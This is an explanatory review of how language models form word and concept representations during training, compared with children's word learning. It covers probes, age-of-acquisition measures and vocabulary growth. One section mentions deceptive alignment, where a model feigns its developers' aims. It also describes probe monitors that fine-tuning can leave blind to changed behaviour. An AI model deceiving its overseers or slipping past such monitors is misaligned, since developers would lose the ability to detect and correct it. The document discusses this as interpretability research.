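# How language models acquire and refine concepts during training, compared with children's word learning

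## What is being compared

Word learning is the process of connecting words with their meanings. Children begin it in their first year. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also come to use words mostly in the right places, but they learn in a different way and from different material. Psychologists have studied children's word learning for generations, at first by keeping diaries. Researchers have only recently been able to follow how models learn words, by looking inside copies that developers save at many points during training.

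The comparison matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Several alignment methods depend on finding concepts such as harm or truth inside a model, and models begin to form those concepts in the same training in which they learn "dog" and "robin".

### What a child has to do

Curtin and Graham (2025), in *English-Learning Infants’ Developing Sound System Guides Their Early Word Learning*, break word learning into steps. The infant has to isolate the sound of the word, find the thing it refers to, store the link between them and recognise the pair later. Isolating the sound is harder than it seems to a literate adult, because speech has no spaces between words. Infants learning English start to use stress for this at about seven months, which helps because 94% of two-syllable English nouns are stressed on the first syllable. By nine months they also use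 the order of sounds, since an English word can begin with "str" but not with "tsr".

Children must also work out what a word refers to. Frank (2024), in *Word Learning*, retells a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which someone points at a rabbit and says "rabbit". Nothing in the scene rules out the possibility that the word means "furry" or "rabbit leg". Nobody can point at the meaning of a word like "of". Children get some help from adults who attend to the same object, and children tend to assume that a new word names a whole object.

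A child who has linked "cow" to one cow does not automatically extend the word to other cows. Taxitari, Twomey and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Infants' Early Word Learning*, let 29 ten-month-olds play with a toy cow and a toy horse while an experimenter named each toy six times. After more naming on a screen, the infants saw pictures of the two toys side by side and heard one of the names. Their share of looking at the named animal rose from 48% before the name to 57% after it. When the experimenters ran the same training but tested with a different cow and a different horse, the share did not rise (49% before, 46% after). These differences are small and come from about two seconds of looking, so they are weak evidence about any one child. But they fit Taxitari and colleagues' suggestion that a first word is a simple link between a sound and an object, which later experience adds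 to.

Vocabulary grows quickly after that, from roughly six words at 12 months to over 50 at 18 months, according to Curtin and Graham. Children understand words before they say them, partly because a partial meaning can be enough for understanding. In Frank's example, a child knows that "gazelle" names an animal but not which one.

### What a language model does instead

A language model in its basic form receives only text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then recomputes that list at each layer, and there are often several dozen layers. These lists are the model's activations. As Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*, the activation at one position in the text can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones, and the prediction comes from the last position after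 the final layer. In "the robin built a nest", then, the activation at "robin" can reflect "the" but not "nest". Any information about birds in that activation has to come from what the model learned in training.

What training changes is the weights, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that determine how each layer's activations follow from those of the layer before. They usually start out random. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, gives the example of the phrase "I like my coffee with cream and", after which the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the next token in the text is "sugar", the error is the surprisal of "sugar":

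$$\text{surprisal} = -\log p(\text{sugar} \mid \text{context})$$

With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a surprisal of 1, and one hundredth gives about 6.6. The training procedure shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error and repeats this over an enormous number of tokens, without ever showing the model the object a word names, such as a robin.

Learning to predict text can produce a category such as "animal" partly because words for similar things appear in similar contexts. A learner that has to predict what follows "robin" and what follows "sparrow" can predict better by treating the two words similarly. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces category structure in models to how often words appear near one another in text.

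Training has two main parts. In pre-training, the first and by far the longest, the model predicts the next token of a large body of text. Post-training then turns this "base" model into an assistant using example dialogues, preferences between answers, and rewards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material such as mathematics and code, a short stage on long documents, and then post-training. The midtraining material deliberately includes instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning, so the base model has already processed assistant-like text before post-training begins. This makes it harder to tell in which part of training the model acquired a concept.

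The Olmo team also released its intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points during training. A series of checkpoints is the closest thing to a growth record for a model. The usual curve of overall error cannot replace it because, as Trott points out, the curve averages over many contexts, and a smooth average can hide that the model learns some things early and others late.

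### How much each learner gets, and of what

Estimates of how much language children hear vary, but not by enough to affect this comparison. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates 100,000 to 1 million words a month, with a rough upper bound of 30 to 40 million by age three. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses about 13,000 words a day, or about 19 million in the first four years. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a contest to train models on roughly as many words as a child hears, uses 2 to 7 million words a year.

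Open models routinely train on trillions of tokens. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens are nearly 150,000 times a child's 40 million words. Many tokens are only pieces of words, so the true ratio is somewhat lower, but correcting for this doesn't close the gap. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, finds at least a thousandfold difference even between the models and very well-read adults.

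The input also differs in kind. A child hears "cup" while holding one. Much of the speech children hear comes from people who are responding to them and who simplify some of what they say. Pre-training text comes without a scene shared by writer and model, and the model can't ask questions or try things out. Children may also have innate knowledge, such as some grasp of objects and agents. Frank proposes all of these differences as possible explanations for children's efficiency, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributes. He also cautions that part of the apparent difference between children and models may come from the tests, because researchers tend to give models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of support.

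### Reading "animal" from an activation

The standard tool for finding a concept inside a model is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's activations without changing the model. In the general method described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), they run texts through the model, collect the activations at some layer, and train the probe to predict a property from them.

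Suppose the property is "animal or not". Researchers collect activations at words such as "sparrow", "horse", "spoon" and "ladder", label each one, and fit a list of probe weights $w$ and a constant $b$. For a new activation $h$ the probe computes

$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p(\text{animal}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let $w = (2, 1, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. If the activation at "robin" is $(0.9, -0.2, 0.4)$, the score is $1.8 - 0.2 - 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.7$, and the probability of "animal" is about 0.67. If the activation at "hammer" is $(-0.3, 0.5, 0.6)$, the score is $-1.2$ and the probability is about 0.23. Neither word was in the training set, so the probe has learned something more general than a list of words.

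The weights $w$ also define a direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the score for "animal". A direction along which a model encodes a concept is called a concept direction. Another way to estimate one is to subtract the average activation of the non-animal words from the average activation of the animal words. According to *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026), a central finding of recent research is that many high-level properties are approximately linear in this way.

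Belinkov reviews studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. A probe that beats chance may therefore show nothing about learning, especially at early checkpoints, so the fair baseline is the untrained model.

### Three senses of having a concept

"The model has the concept *animal*" can mean that the model uses the word correctly, for instance by completing "a robin is a kind of" with "bird" or "animal" rather than "tool". It can also mean that the model's activations carry the information in a form a probe can read, or that the model relies on this information, so that changing it inside the model changes the output. These three properties often occur together and are easy to confuse.

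Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, offer a case in which they come apart. They compared four models on a set of category questions that all four had already answered correctly, which settles correct use in advance. They then estimated a direction for each category and asked two things: whether the directions identified the right category for a new item, and whether subtracting one category's direction and adding another's made the new category the more probable answer. For living things, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 0.90 on reading and 0.65 on changing the answer. Qwen3 14B scored 0.80 and 0.12. On readability the two models look much alike, and on reliance they look nothing alike. (A low score on the second test doesn't prove that the model ignores the category. It may use the information in a form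 that the edit did not touch.)

A concept can also be readable in a model that does not use it correctly. Laubrock tested whether models could judge the truth of statements, including some containing "not". Probes recovered the truth of these negated statements almost perfectly from every model, but several base models gave answers that did not reflect it, and post-training corrected those answers. A study that looked only at the answers would therefore have dated the concept to post-training, later than a study that used only probes.

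For children, researchers mostly have evidence of correct use. Looking times record what a child does, as does the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory (CDI), a vocabulary checklist for parents that *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) calls a gold-standard measure. Researchers have to infer from such behaviour what a child relies on when choosing a word, whereas in a model they can test this by intervening. The comparison between children and models is therefore strongest for correct use.

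A concept is *stable* when its direction, readability and effect on behaviour change little with further training. It is *legible* when an outside method can recover it from the model and show that it affects what the model does, so legibility requires both readability and reliance. A concept can have either property without the other. The direction of a legible concept may change by the next checkpoint, and a concept could in principle remain unchanged through most of training in a form that no current method can recover.

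### Why alignment researchers care

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Developers can also use concept directions to monitor and steer a model's internal activations. In monitoring, a probe runs on the activations while the model works and raises an alarm when, say, the score for "deception" goes up. In steering, developers add a concept direction to the activations to push behaviour towards the concept, or subtract it to push behaviour away.

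Both uses depend on the assumption that a single direction represents the concept. That seems safe for "animal", but *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* cites studies suggesting that refusal and truthfulness each take up several dimensions. If so, a single direction captures only part of each concept.

They also assume that the direction represents the concept it is labelled with. A probe that separates harmful requests from harmless ones may be detecting rude wording instead, and it would appear just as accurate on similar examples. Laubrock cites work in which steering a model along a direction that distinguishes a concept promoted the opposite behaviour.

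Finally, developers who fit a probe on one checkpoint and continue training assume that the direction will not move, usually without measuring it. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, likens the study of finished models to an autopsy and argues for watching concepts and mechanisms as they form, while developers can still change the training. Even a stable direction may not be enough for monitoring. In one of Laubrock's experiments, adding 2,000 correctly labelled examples to a model's fine-tuning data changed how the model answered when asked whether a person or an AI had written a text. Its answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages and reversed on chat messages, but probes on the texts themselves changed little, so a monitor built on those probes would have given much the same readings before and after.

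## When a word counts as learned, and which words come first

To say when a model acquires "harm" or "truth", we need a rule for when a learner has acquired something. Developmental psychologists have had such a rule for single words for years, and researchers have adapted it to language models. Comparisons using this rule show that children and models learn the same words in sharply different orders.

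### How a child's word gets an age

The CDI covers several hundred everyday words, and an open database called Wordbank collects the completed checklists from many families. For each word, researchers calculate the share of children who say it at each age and fit an S-shaped curve to those shares:

$$p(\text{age}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b \cdot \text{age})}}$$

The word's age of acquisition is the age at which the curve reaches 50%. That happens when $a + b \cdot \text{age} = 0$, so Feng and colleagues calculate the age as $-a/b$. With $a = -10$ and $b = 0.5$ per month, for example, half of children say the word at 20 months and 88% say it at 24 months. In *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) give Wordbank ages of 20.0 months for "water", 23.3 for "go" and 27.8 for "the".

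These ages describe a group, and an individual child may say "water" many months earlier or later. They also depend on what parents notice and remember. They are based on when a child says a word, even if the child understood it months before. A mark on the list also doesn't show whether the child says "cow" to cows in general or only to one toy.

A checklist that records whether a child says "the" doesn't show whether the child also leaves it out where it is needed. For *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition* (La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues, 2025), annotators went through transcripts of four children's recorded speech and marked every place where the child needed "the" or "a" but left it out, as in "It has book inside it". The children used articles in some places and omitted them in others.

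### The same rule applied to a model

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen adapted the 50% rule to models. They trained four models from scratch on the same books and Wikipedia articles. Two of them, GPT-2 and BERT, were transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. GPT-2 predicts a word from the words before it, while BERT fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides. The other two were LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. One LSTM used only the preceding words, and the other used the words on both sides. Chang and Bergen kept only the 611 of the 651 CDI words that were single tokens for these models.

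For each word, they collected up to 512 examples from text that the models had not trained on. At 208 checkpoints, most of them early in training, they measured each model's average surprisal at the word across these examples. This gave a learning curve that generally fell during training. They smoothed it by fitting a sigmoid, the same S-shaped curve that researchers fit to the children's data.

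As the equivalent of "half of children", they chose a cutoff halfway between the surprisal from random guessing and the lowest surprisal the model reaches for that word. The age of acquisition is the training step at which the fitted curve crosses this cutoff, expressed as a base-10 logarithm, so step 1,000 is 3 and step 10,000 is 4.

The word "for" in the LSTM shows how the rule works. The vocabulary has 30,004 tokens, so random guessing gives a surprisal of $\log_2 30{,}004 \approx 14.9$. The lowest surprisal the LSTM reached for "for" was 4.4. The cutoff is therefore

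$$\frac{14.9 + 4.4}{2} = 9.65$$

The word "for" counts as learned once its surprisal falls to 9.65, which means the model gives it a probability of about 1 in 800 in the places where it occurs. Random guessing would give it a probability of 1 in 30,000, and the model's best was about 1 in 21. These are geometric averages because the procedure averages logarithms.

A common word can reach this cutoff easily. The word "for" makes up roughly one in a hundred tokens of English, so a model that ignored context and always predicted "for" at that rate would have a surprisal of 6.6, well below the cutoff. For a word that occurs once in a million tokens, the same approach gives a surprisal of 19.9, which is worse than random guessing. Chang and Bergen saw this with "lollipop", whose surprisal rose early in training before it fell. A rare word can reach its cutoff only when the model starts to use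 context, so the rule itself creates some of the link between frequency and early learning.

A simpler rule would take the midpoint of the fitted sigmoid, but it can fail badly. For "for", the best-fitting sigmoid has its upper end at a surprisal of more than 156,000, and its midpoint falls at $10^{-9.6}$ steps, before training has begun. Chang and Bergen also tried replacing the 50% cutoff with cutoffs from 10% to 90% of the distance, in steps of 10%. Across this range, the probability required for "for" rises from about 1 in 15,000 to about 1 in 44. Changing the cutoff changes when words count as learned, but nearly all the significant effects on the order of learning kept their direction, so the findings about order don't depend on the choice of 50%.

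A remaining weakness is that each word has its own cutoff. If a model's lowest surprisal for a word was 12, the word would still count as learned at 13.45, a probability of about 1 in 11,000. Words with a lower final surprisal also tended to be learned earlier, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 across the four models. Word frequency explained most of this relationship, and the correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.46 once Chang and Bergen controlled for it. Researchers therefore need checkpoints from training, because the finished model is a poor guide to when it learned a word.

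### What predicts the order

Chang and Bergen tested five properties of words that earlier research had linked to the age at which children learn them: frequency, concreteness, length in letters, word class, and the average length of utterances containing the word. They measured frequency and utterance length separately in the models' training text and in speech to children.

Frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variation in the models' ages of acquisition and about 1% of the variation in children's. All five properties together explained 92% to 95% for the models and 43% for children. So a model learns these words nearly in order of frequency.

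Other things being equal, children learn common words earlier. The 1% understates this effect because children learn some very common words, such as "if" and "the", late. When Ficarra and colleagues repeated the analysis with a smaller set of words, adding frequency to the other four properties raised the explained variation in the age at which children learn words from 36% to 42%.

The models' earliest words included "a", "for", "the", "he" and "you", and their last included "giraffe", "crayon", "popsicle" and "zebra". Children's earliest words included "mommy", "ball", "no" and "woof", and their last included "if", "would" and "country". Children learned "if" late even though they hear it more often than about 90% of other words.

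The directions in the table come from Chang and Bergen's regressions, which include all five properties together. The percentages are the variation each property explains alone in Ficarra and colleagues' analysis, which used a GPT-2 model trained on about 600 million words.

| Property | Direction in children | Direction in models | Explained alone, children | Explained alone, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
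| Frequency | Common words earlier | Common words earlier | 0.4% | 61% |
| Concreteness | Concrete words earlier | No significant effect | 26% | 30% |
| Word class | Nouns first, function words last | Verbs and adjectives before nouns and function words in GPT-2 and the one-directional LSTM; no significant effect in the other two | 20% | 30% |
| Letters in the word | Short words earlier | Long words earlier | 0% | 14% |
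| Utterance length | Words from short utterances earlier | Same, except in the one-directional LSTM | 3% | 7% |

In Ficarra and colleagues' data, frequency alone explained 61.4% of the variation in when the model learned words, and adding the other four properties raised that to only 61.6%. Frequency also accounts for most of the apparent effect of concreteness on the model, which is about as large as in children. Concrete words tend to be rarer, so a model that learns common words first will also learn abstract words first, whereas children learn concrete words earlier.

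The effect of word length is more surprising, because these models process tokens and have no direct information about how many letters a word has. Chang and Bergen suggest that short words tend to have more meanings, which would make them harder to predict. For children, short words are easier to pick out of speech and to say. Utterance length is the only property besides frequency that has much the same effect in models and children, so Chang and Bergen think learning from word patterns might explain part of its effect in children.

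Two things limit the comparison. The children were learning English, and some studies have found that children learning Korean or Mandarin acquire verbs before nouns. The models' training text was also very different from speech to children. Its sentences averaged about 15 tokens, against 4.5 in the speech, and the frequencies of the CDI words in the two sources correlated at only 0.78.

### From word frequencies to fuller context

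Frequency dominates the order partly because models learn frequencies first. Chang and Bergen compared each model's predictions during training with two very simple predictors. One gives every word its overall frequency, whatever the context. The other looks only at neighbouring words, and for GPT-2 that means the single word before. They measured the distance from a simple predictor $P$ to the model $Q$ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree exactly:

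$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log_2 \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

All four models' predictions first moved towards the single-word frequencies and then away from them. They kept moving towards the word-pair predictions for a while before moving away from those too. For example, after "I like my coffee with cream and", a model in the first phase would favour words that are common everywhere, such as "the". In the second phase, it would favour words that often follow "and". It would use "coffee" and "cream" to predict "sugar" only later.

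The design of transformers does not force them to start with neighbouring words, since they have to learn what a word's position means. Chang and Bergen suggest that this order of learning may follow from the task of predicting text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) supports this with evidence from 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, including two types of network that are not transformers. It compares the models' predictions with those based on sequences of one to five words. The match with single-word frequency peaked first, then the match with progressively longer sequences, and runs from different random starting weights gave almost identical curves. Later in training, the predictions of larger models moved further from those based on short sequences.

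A model's output shows the first phase. La Fiandra and colleagues gave 100 lines of a parent's speech to Pythia-70m, a small open model, at 15 points in training. At step 128, the earliest they used, the model repeated the parent's line and then added something like "and the the the". Every article it produced was "the", and none was in an appropriate place. With further training, it used "the" and "a" about equally often.

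The four children ended up with a similar balance but started with the opposite imbalance, using "a" more than "the" even though "the" is about twice as common in English. La Fiandra and colleagues propose that "the" is harder to understand because it implies that the listener can tell which thing the speaker means. They cite an experiment in which infants watched one person ask another for "the ball" when there were two identical balls, only one of which the person asking could see. Infants of 19 months expected the helper to hand over that ball, whereas 14-month-olds accepted either.

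The evidence from the model is weaker than "100% the" suggests. La Fiandra and colleagues had the model produce its most probable token every time, so a model that gave "the" a probability of 6% and "a" 3% would still always write "the". They warn that this may exaggerate the early preference for "the". The evidence from children comes from only four children, and some experiments that prompt children to speak have found that they overuse "the". Still, one would expect an early run of "the" from a model that has learned little except word frequencies.

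A model can learn "the" early without using it as a child does. According to *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026), models trained on text similar in amount and kind to what a child might plausibly encounter lacked the knowledge of articles and similar words that English-learning children show by age two or three. Predicting the right article, combining articles freely with different nouns, and choosing between articles to suit the conversation were separate abilities, and doing well on one did not guarantee doing well on the others.

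### Other tests of whether a word is learned

Knowing a word includes knowing where it doesn't belong, but measuring surprisal only where the word does belong doesn't test this. A model could do well on "dog" by giving it a high probability everywhere. Ficarra and colleagues therefore compared nine measures, combining three sets of contexts with three ways of scoring the model.

The contexts were those in which the word occurs, those in which another word occurs, or both together. Chang and Bergen's measure uses only contexts $c_1, \dots, c_M$ that really precede the word $w$, and averages the model's surprisal over them:

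$$\hat{\sigma}_{+}(w) = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log q(w \mid c_m)$$

With contexts that precede other words, the same formula should give a rising curve, because a model that has learned "dog" gives it a lower probability where it doesn't fit. The second scoring method weights each context by how strongly the model itself associates it with the word. The third replaces surprisal with the gap between the log probabilities that the model and a much larger reference model, Llama 3.1 8B, give the word. If the reference model gives "dog" a probability of 1 in 4 and the smaller model gives it 1 in 16, the gap in base-2 logarithms is 2. This method allows for contexts where "dog" is hard to predict even for a model that has learned the word well.

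Some of these curves rise and fall during training, so a halfway point means little. Ficarra and colleagues instead dated a word to the first step $t$ after which its measure stayed within a narrow band until training ended:

$$\max_{s,\,s' \geq t} \left| \sigma(w, s) - \sigma(w, s') \right| < 0.07$$

This rule finds when the model's performance on a word stops changing, whereas Chang and Bergen's finds when the model is halfway to its best performance. Anyone who wants to say when a model learned a concept such as harm also has to choose between them, since a model may use a concept fairly well long before its use stops changing.

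Ficarra and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on three collections of text. CHILDES contains 29 million tokens of speech to children. The BabyLM collection has 100 million words and mixes speech to children with children's stories, dialogue, subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. The largest collection has about 600 million words from books, Wikipedia and film subtitles. The researchers saved many checkpoints of each model to estimate when it learned each word, then compared these estimates with the ages at which children learn the words, taken from Wordbank.

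With the largest collection, plain surprisal in the right contexts gave an age for all 262 words in the analysis, as did the gap to the reference model in either the right or the wrong contexts. The measures that used the model's own weighting of contexts gave ages for only 197 to 215 words. With CHILDES, a limit stricter than 0.07 left up to half of the words without an age.

A measure is also of little use for ordering words if it gives them nearly the same age of acquisition. By surprisal in the wrong contexts, "the", "water" and "climb" were all learned at nearly the same late point in training, and the five word properties together explained only 8% of the variation in age. They explained 3% when age was based on the gap to the reference model in the wrong contexts. The two measures based on the right contexts are the most useful for ordering words, and the orders they give mostly follow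 word frequency.

None of the nine measures gave an order much like children's. Across all three collections, no correlation with the ages at which children learn the words was stronger than 0.31 in either direction. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for less than 10% of the variation, and it is the strongest of 27 results, so some of its size may be luck. The models trained on CHILDES, the text closest to what young children hear, did not match children's order best. On some measures the BabyLM models did, but the collections differ in both size and content, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

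The mismatch shows in eight words that Ficarra and colleagues picked out, one common and one rare from each of four word classes. Children learn them in the order "water", "off", "orange", "go", "good", "puzzle", "climb", "the". Measured by surprisal in the right contexts, the model trained on the largest collection learned them in the order "the", "go", "good", "off", "water", "climb", "orange", "puzzle".

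Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, raise a different objection. Researchers normally measure a word's surprisal in context, so it can't show whether a model recognises the word on its own. They borrowed a task from psychology in which people decide which of two strings is a real word. Each pair contained a real word, such as "sending", and an invented one, such as "monding". A model passed if it gave the real word the higher probability when only a space came before each string.

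Models that split text into pieces of words, as nearly all large models do, were surprisingly bad at telling real words from made-up ones without context. The best chose the real word 87.8% of the time for common words, the smallest Pythia model scored 67%, and one GPT-2 model did worse than guessing. When a suitable sentence came before the word, nearly all of them scored above 90%. Models that processed single letters chose correctly 97% to 99% of the time without context. A word can therefore have low surprisal in sentences even though the model has trouble telling it from a made-up word when it appears alone.

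The way a model splits text also changed what it learned first. The letter-based models learned to recognise words before they learned grammar, which is closer to the usual sequence in children, while the models that used pieces of words improved at both together. An order of learning found in one kind of model may therefore depend on a design choice like this one and may not hold for language models in general. Bunzeck and Zarrieß tested only small letter-based models, so nobody knows whether the difference would hold for a large one.

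### A similar order in grammar

The closest match between children and models is in how they learn sentence structure. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 GPT-2 models on the same Wikipedia text, each with a different random start. Every 100 training steps, they tested the models on 96 sets of sentence pairs, most of which contrasted a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. A model passed a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

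They compared three of these tests with recordings of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to nearly six years. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions with words such as "what", and then relative clauses, as in "The boy that I saw sang". The models' tests covered subject-verb agreement in the same three kinds of sentence. In 46 of the 48 models, the order matched the children's.

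Three items can come in six orders, so a single model would match the children's order by chance one time in six. The 48 models had the same design and training text, so they are more like one learner observed many times than 48 independent learners. The result is solid evidence that this kind of model learns these three items in this order, but much weaker evidence for a cause shared with children. Simple sentences are also more common and less complex than relative clauses, and Evanson and colleagues say they could not separate the effects of frequency and complexity.

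A follow-up analysis by Evanson and colleagues weakens the match further. A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will wrongly choose "are" in "The cat of the ladies is hungry". On sentences where this shortcut gives the wrong verb, the models never rose above chance for relative clauses and barely reached chance for questions. They had passed the full relative-clause test because the shortcut often gives the right answer. A larger GPT-2 trained on over 200 times as much text scored above 75% on these difficult sentences, so some models can get past the shortcut.

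Evanson and colleagues also found that the models learned skills in parallel. Scores on tests that took a long time to master were already improving within the first 300 steps, though more slowly. Ranking skills by age of acquisition can therefore make learning look like a series of stages even when the models start learning all the skills at the same time.

### Whether the missing ingredient is the senses

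Chang and Bergen attribute the differences in which words children and models learn first mainly to children's experience of objects and people, which could explain why children learn nouns and concrete words early. Portelance, Degen and Frank, in *Predicting Age of Acquisition in Early Word Learning Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained an LSTM on speech to children and used its average surprisal at each word to predict when children learn the word. Surprisal improved on frequency as a predictor for function words and predicates (mainly verbs and adjectives), but not for nouns. This fits the idea that children learn "ball" largely from experience with balls and depend more on surrounding language to learn "if".

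A result in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* fits less well with the expectation that text should help most with function words. The contest also scored models on predicting the age at which children learn each word. Typical errors were about two months overall but about 2.6 months for function words. The entries' errors on this test differed by only a few hundredths of a month, and no entry beat a standard baseline model.

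A simpler explanation that researchers need to rule out is that the models trained on the wrong text. Perhaps a model would learn words in a child's order if it trained on the language a child hears. Researchers can test this with video from cameras that children wear on their heads. For the BabyView project, families recorded their children's everyday lives at home and filled in a CDI about every three months, so researchers have both the language around each child and a record of the child's vocabulary. Feng and colleagues trained models on transcripts from 20 of these families. The models' surprisal at CDI words predicted children's ages no better than word frequency did.

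Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, used a newer release with about 4.7 million words to test whether the order in which their models learned words helped predict the ages at which children learn them. They first predicted those ages from frequency, concreteness and word class, and then added the models' learning order. They compared the two sets of predictions using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards accuracy and penalises extra predictors, with lower values better. They had decided in advance to count a drop of more than 2 as an improvement, but the score rose by 0.66.

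Feng and Frank also matched each child with a model trained on speech from that child's home. These models predicted speech from the same home clearly better than speech from other homes, mostly because of differences in vocabulary. They were also slightly better at separating the words the child could say from those they could not. Counting how often each word occurred in the home worked slightly better still, and after Feng and Frank allowed for frequency, the models' advantage reversed.

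Making the training text more childlike is therefore not enough to make models learn words in a childlike order, at least in these experiments. The test is limited, because 4.7 million words is well below what a child hears in the first few years, and the models learned little about meaning from it. On Feng and Frank's main measure, the models' word similarities correlated with people's judgments at only about 0.05. A model that has barely learned what words mean may not be able to show a childlike order. However, Ficarra and colleagues' models trained on CHILDES had about six times as much text, and their learning order did not resemble children's either.

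Models can learn rough word categories from transcripts of speech to a single child, even though this training doesn't make them learn words in the child's order. In *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input*, Qin, Wang and Lake trained six types of model on speech to individual children. Each child's transcripts contained only 210,000 to 240,000 words, and one set came from head-camera recordings. The models separated nouns from verbs and grouped words for animals, clothing and body parts.

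All of these models trained on transcripts without the video. Their failure rules out a competing explanation, which makes the senses a more likely one, but it doesn't test the role of the senses directly. A direct test would train the same model on the same recordings with and without the images, then check whether it learns words like "ball" earlier with them. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from 2024 work by Zhuang and colleagues, cited by Ficarra and colleagues, in which models trained on images as well as text could learn in a more human-like way.

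Images would still leave out the child's side of the conversation. Children choose what to say, and at first they say one word at a time. Ficarra and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why concrete words come first. A child can get a ball by saying just "ball", but "if" is no use without other words. Wordbank's usual ages are based on the words children say, and the models' ages on the words they can predict, so this difference may explain some of the gap. Ages based on parents' reports of which words a child understands would help to show how much of the gap it explains.

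## Whether learning speeds up with experience

Children's vocabulary grows slowly at first and then much faster. According to *Event-related potentials during word mapping to object shape predict toddlers' vocabulary size*, children learn words about twice as fast between 18 and 24 months as in the six months before. Psychologists call this the vocabulary spurt, although *Parental Report via a Mobile App* notes that not every child switches clearly from slow to fast learning. *Sociodemographic and Pre-Linguistic Factors in Early Vocabulary Acquisition* repeats the traditional view that children gain a new way of learning words once they know about 50.

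If each word a child knows makes the next one easier to learn, the age at which a child learns a word depends on what the child already knows. It would then be important to know whether the same is true of language models.

### A spurt without faster learning

*Defusing the childhood vocabulary explosion* (McMurray, 2007) showed that a spurt doesn't require any change in the learner. It happens as long as the learner works on many words at once and few of them are easy. McMurray simulated 10,000 words, each of which gained one point at every time step and counted as learned when it reached its own threshold. The thresholds followed a bell curve. The simulated learner acquired 1,481 words in the first 2,600 steps and another 3,966 in the next 600. Vocabulary growth still sped up when each learned word made the remaining words harder.

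Psychologists call models of this kind accumulators. Each word is like a bucket, and each time the child hears the word, a drop falls in. The child learns the word when the bucket is full.

McMurray expects the same pattern in any system that learns many things in parallel, which would include a language model. A sudden rise in the number of concepts researchers can detect at each checkpoint wouldn't be enough to show that the model had started to learn differently, because many concepts of similar difficulty may have reached their thresholds together.

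### Measuring acceleration in children

To find out whether learning itself speeds up, researchers have to separate a child's progress from the difficulty of the words. Frank did this in 2026 with a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each child $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each word $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability that the child says the word depends only on the gap between them:

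$$P(\text{child } i \text{ says word } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}}{1 + e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}}$$

Ability then grows with age $t$:

$$\theta_i(t) = \xi_i + \kappa_i \log(t/a_0) + \log H$$

Here $\xi_i$ is how efficiently the child learns at the reference age $a_0$, which Frank set at 18 months. $H$ is the number of waking hours in a month, about 365, and is the same for everyone. As the child gets older, the drops in the bucket stay the same size if the exponent $\kappa_i$ (kappa) is 1 and get bigger if it is above 1.

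Together, the two equations imply that the odds of a child saying a word rise in proportion to $t^{\kappa}$. A child with a 20% chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months has odds of 0.25. By 24 months, the child is 1.2 times as old. With $\kappa = 1$, the odds rise to $0.25 \times 1.2 = 0.30$, a chance of 23%. With $\kappa = 10.6$, they rise to $0.25 \times 1.2^{10.6} \approx 1.73$, a chance of 63%. In the second case, a month of listening at 24 months adds nearly six times as much to the odds as a month at 20 months.

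Frank fitted the model to five collections of CDI checklists, covering 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. Parents had filled in at least three checklists for each child. A single checklist would not have been enough, because a child with a large vocabulary at 20 months could have been an efficient learner from the start or sped up later.

| Dataset | Children | Average κ | Standard deviation between children |
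|---|---|---|---|
| American English (Marchman) | 162 | 10.6 | 6.60 |
| American English (Thal) | 639 | 11.5 | 3.19 |
| Japanese | 96 | 11.6 | 5.45 |
| American English (Smith) | 152 | 12.9 | 5.14 |
| Norwegian | 792 | 13.3 | 5.65 |

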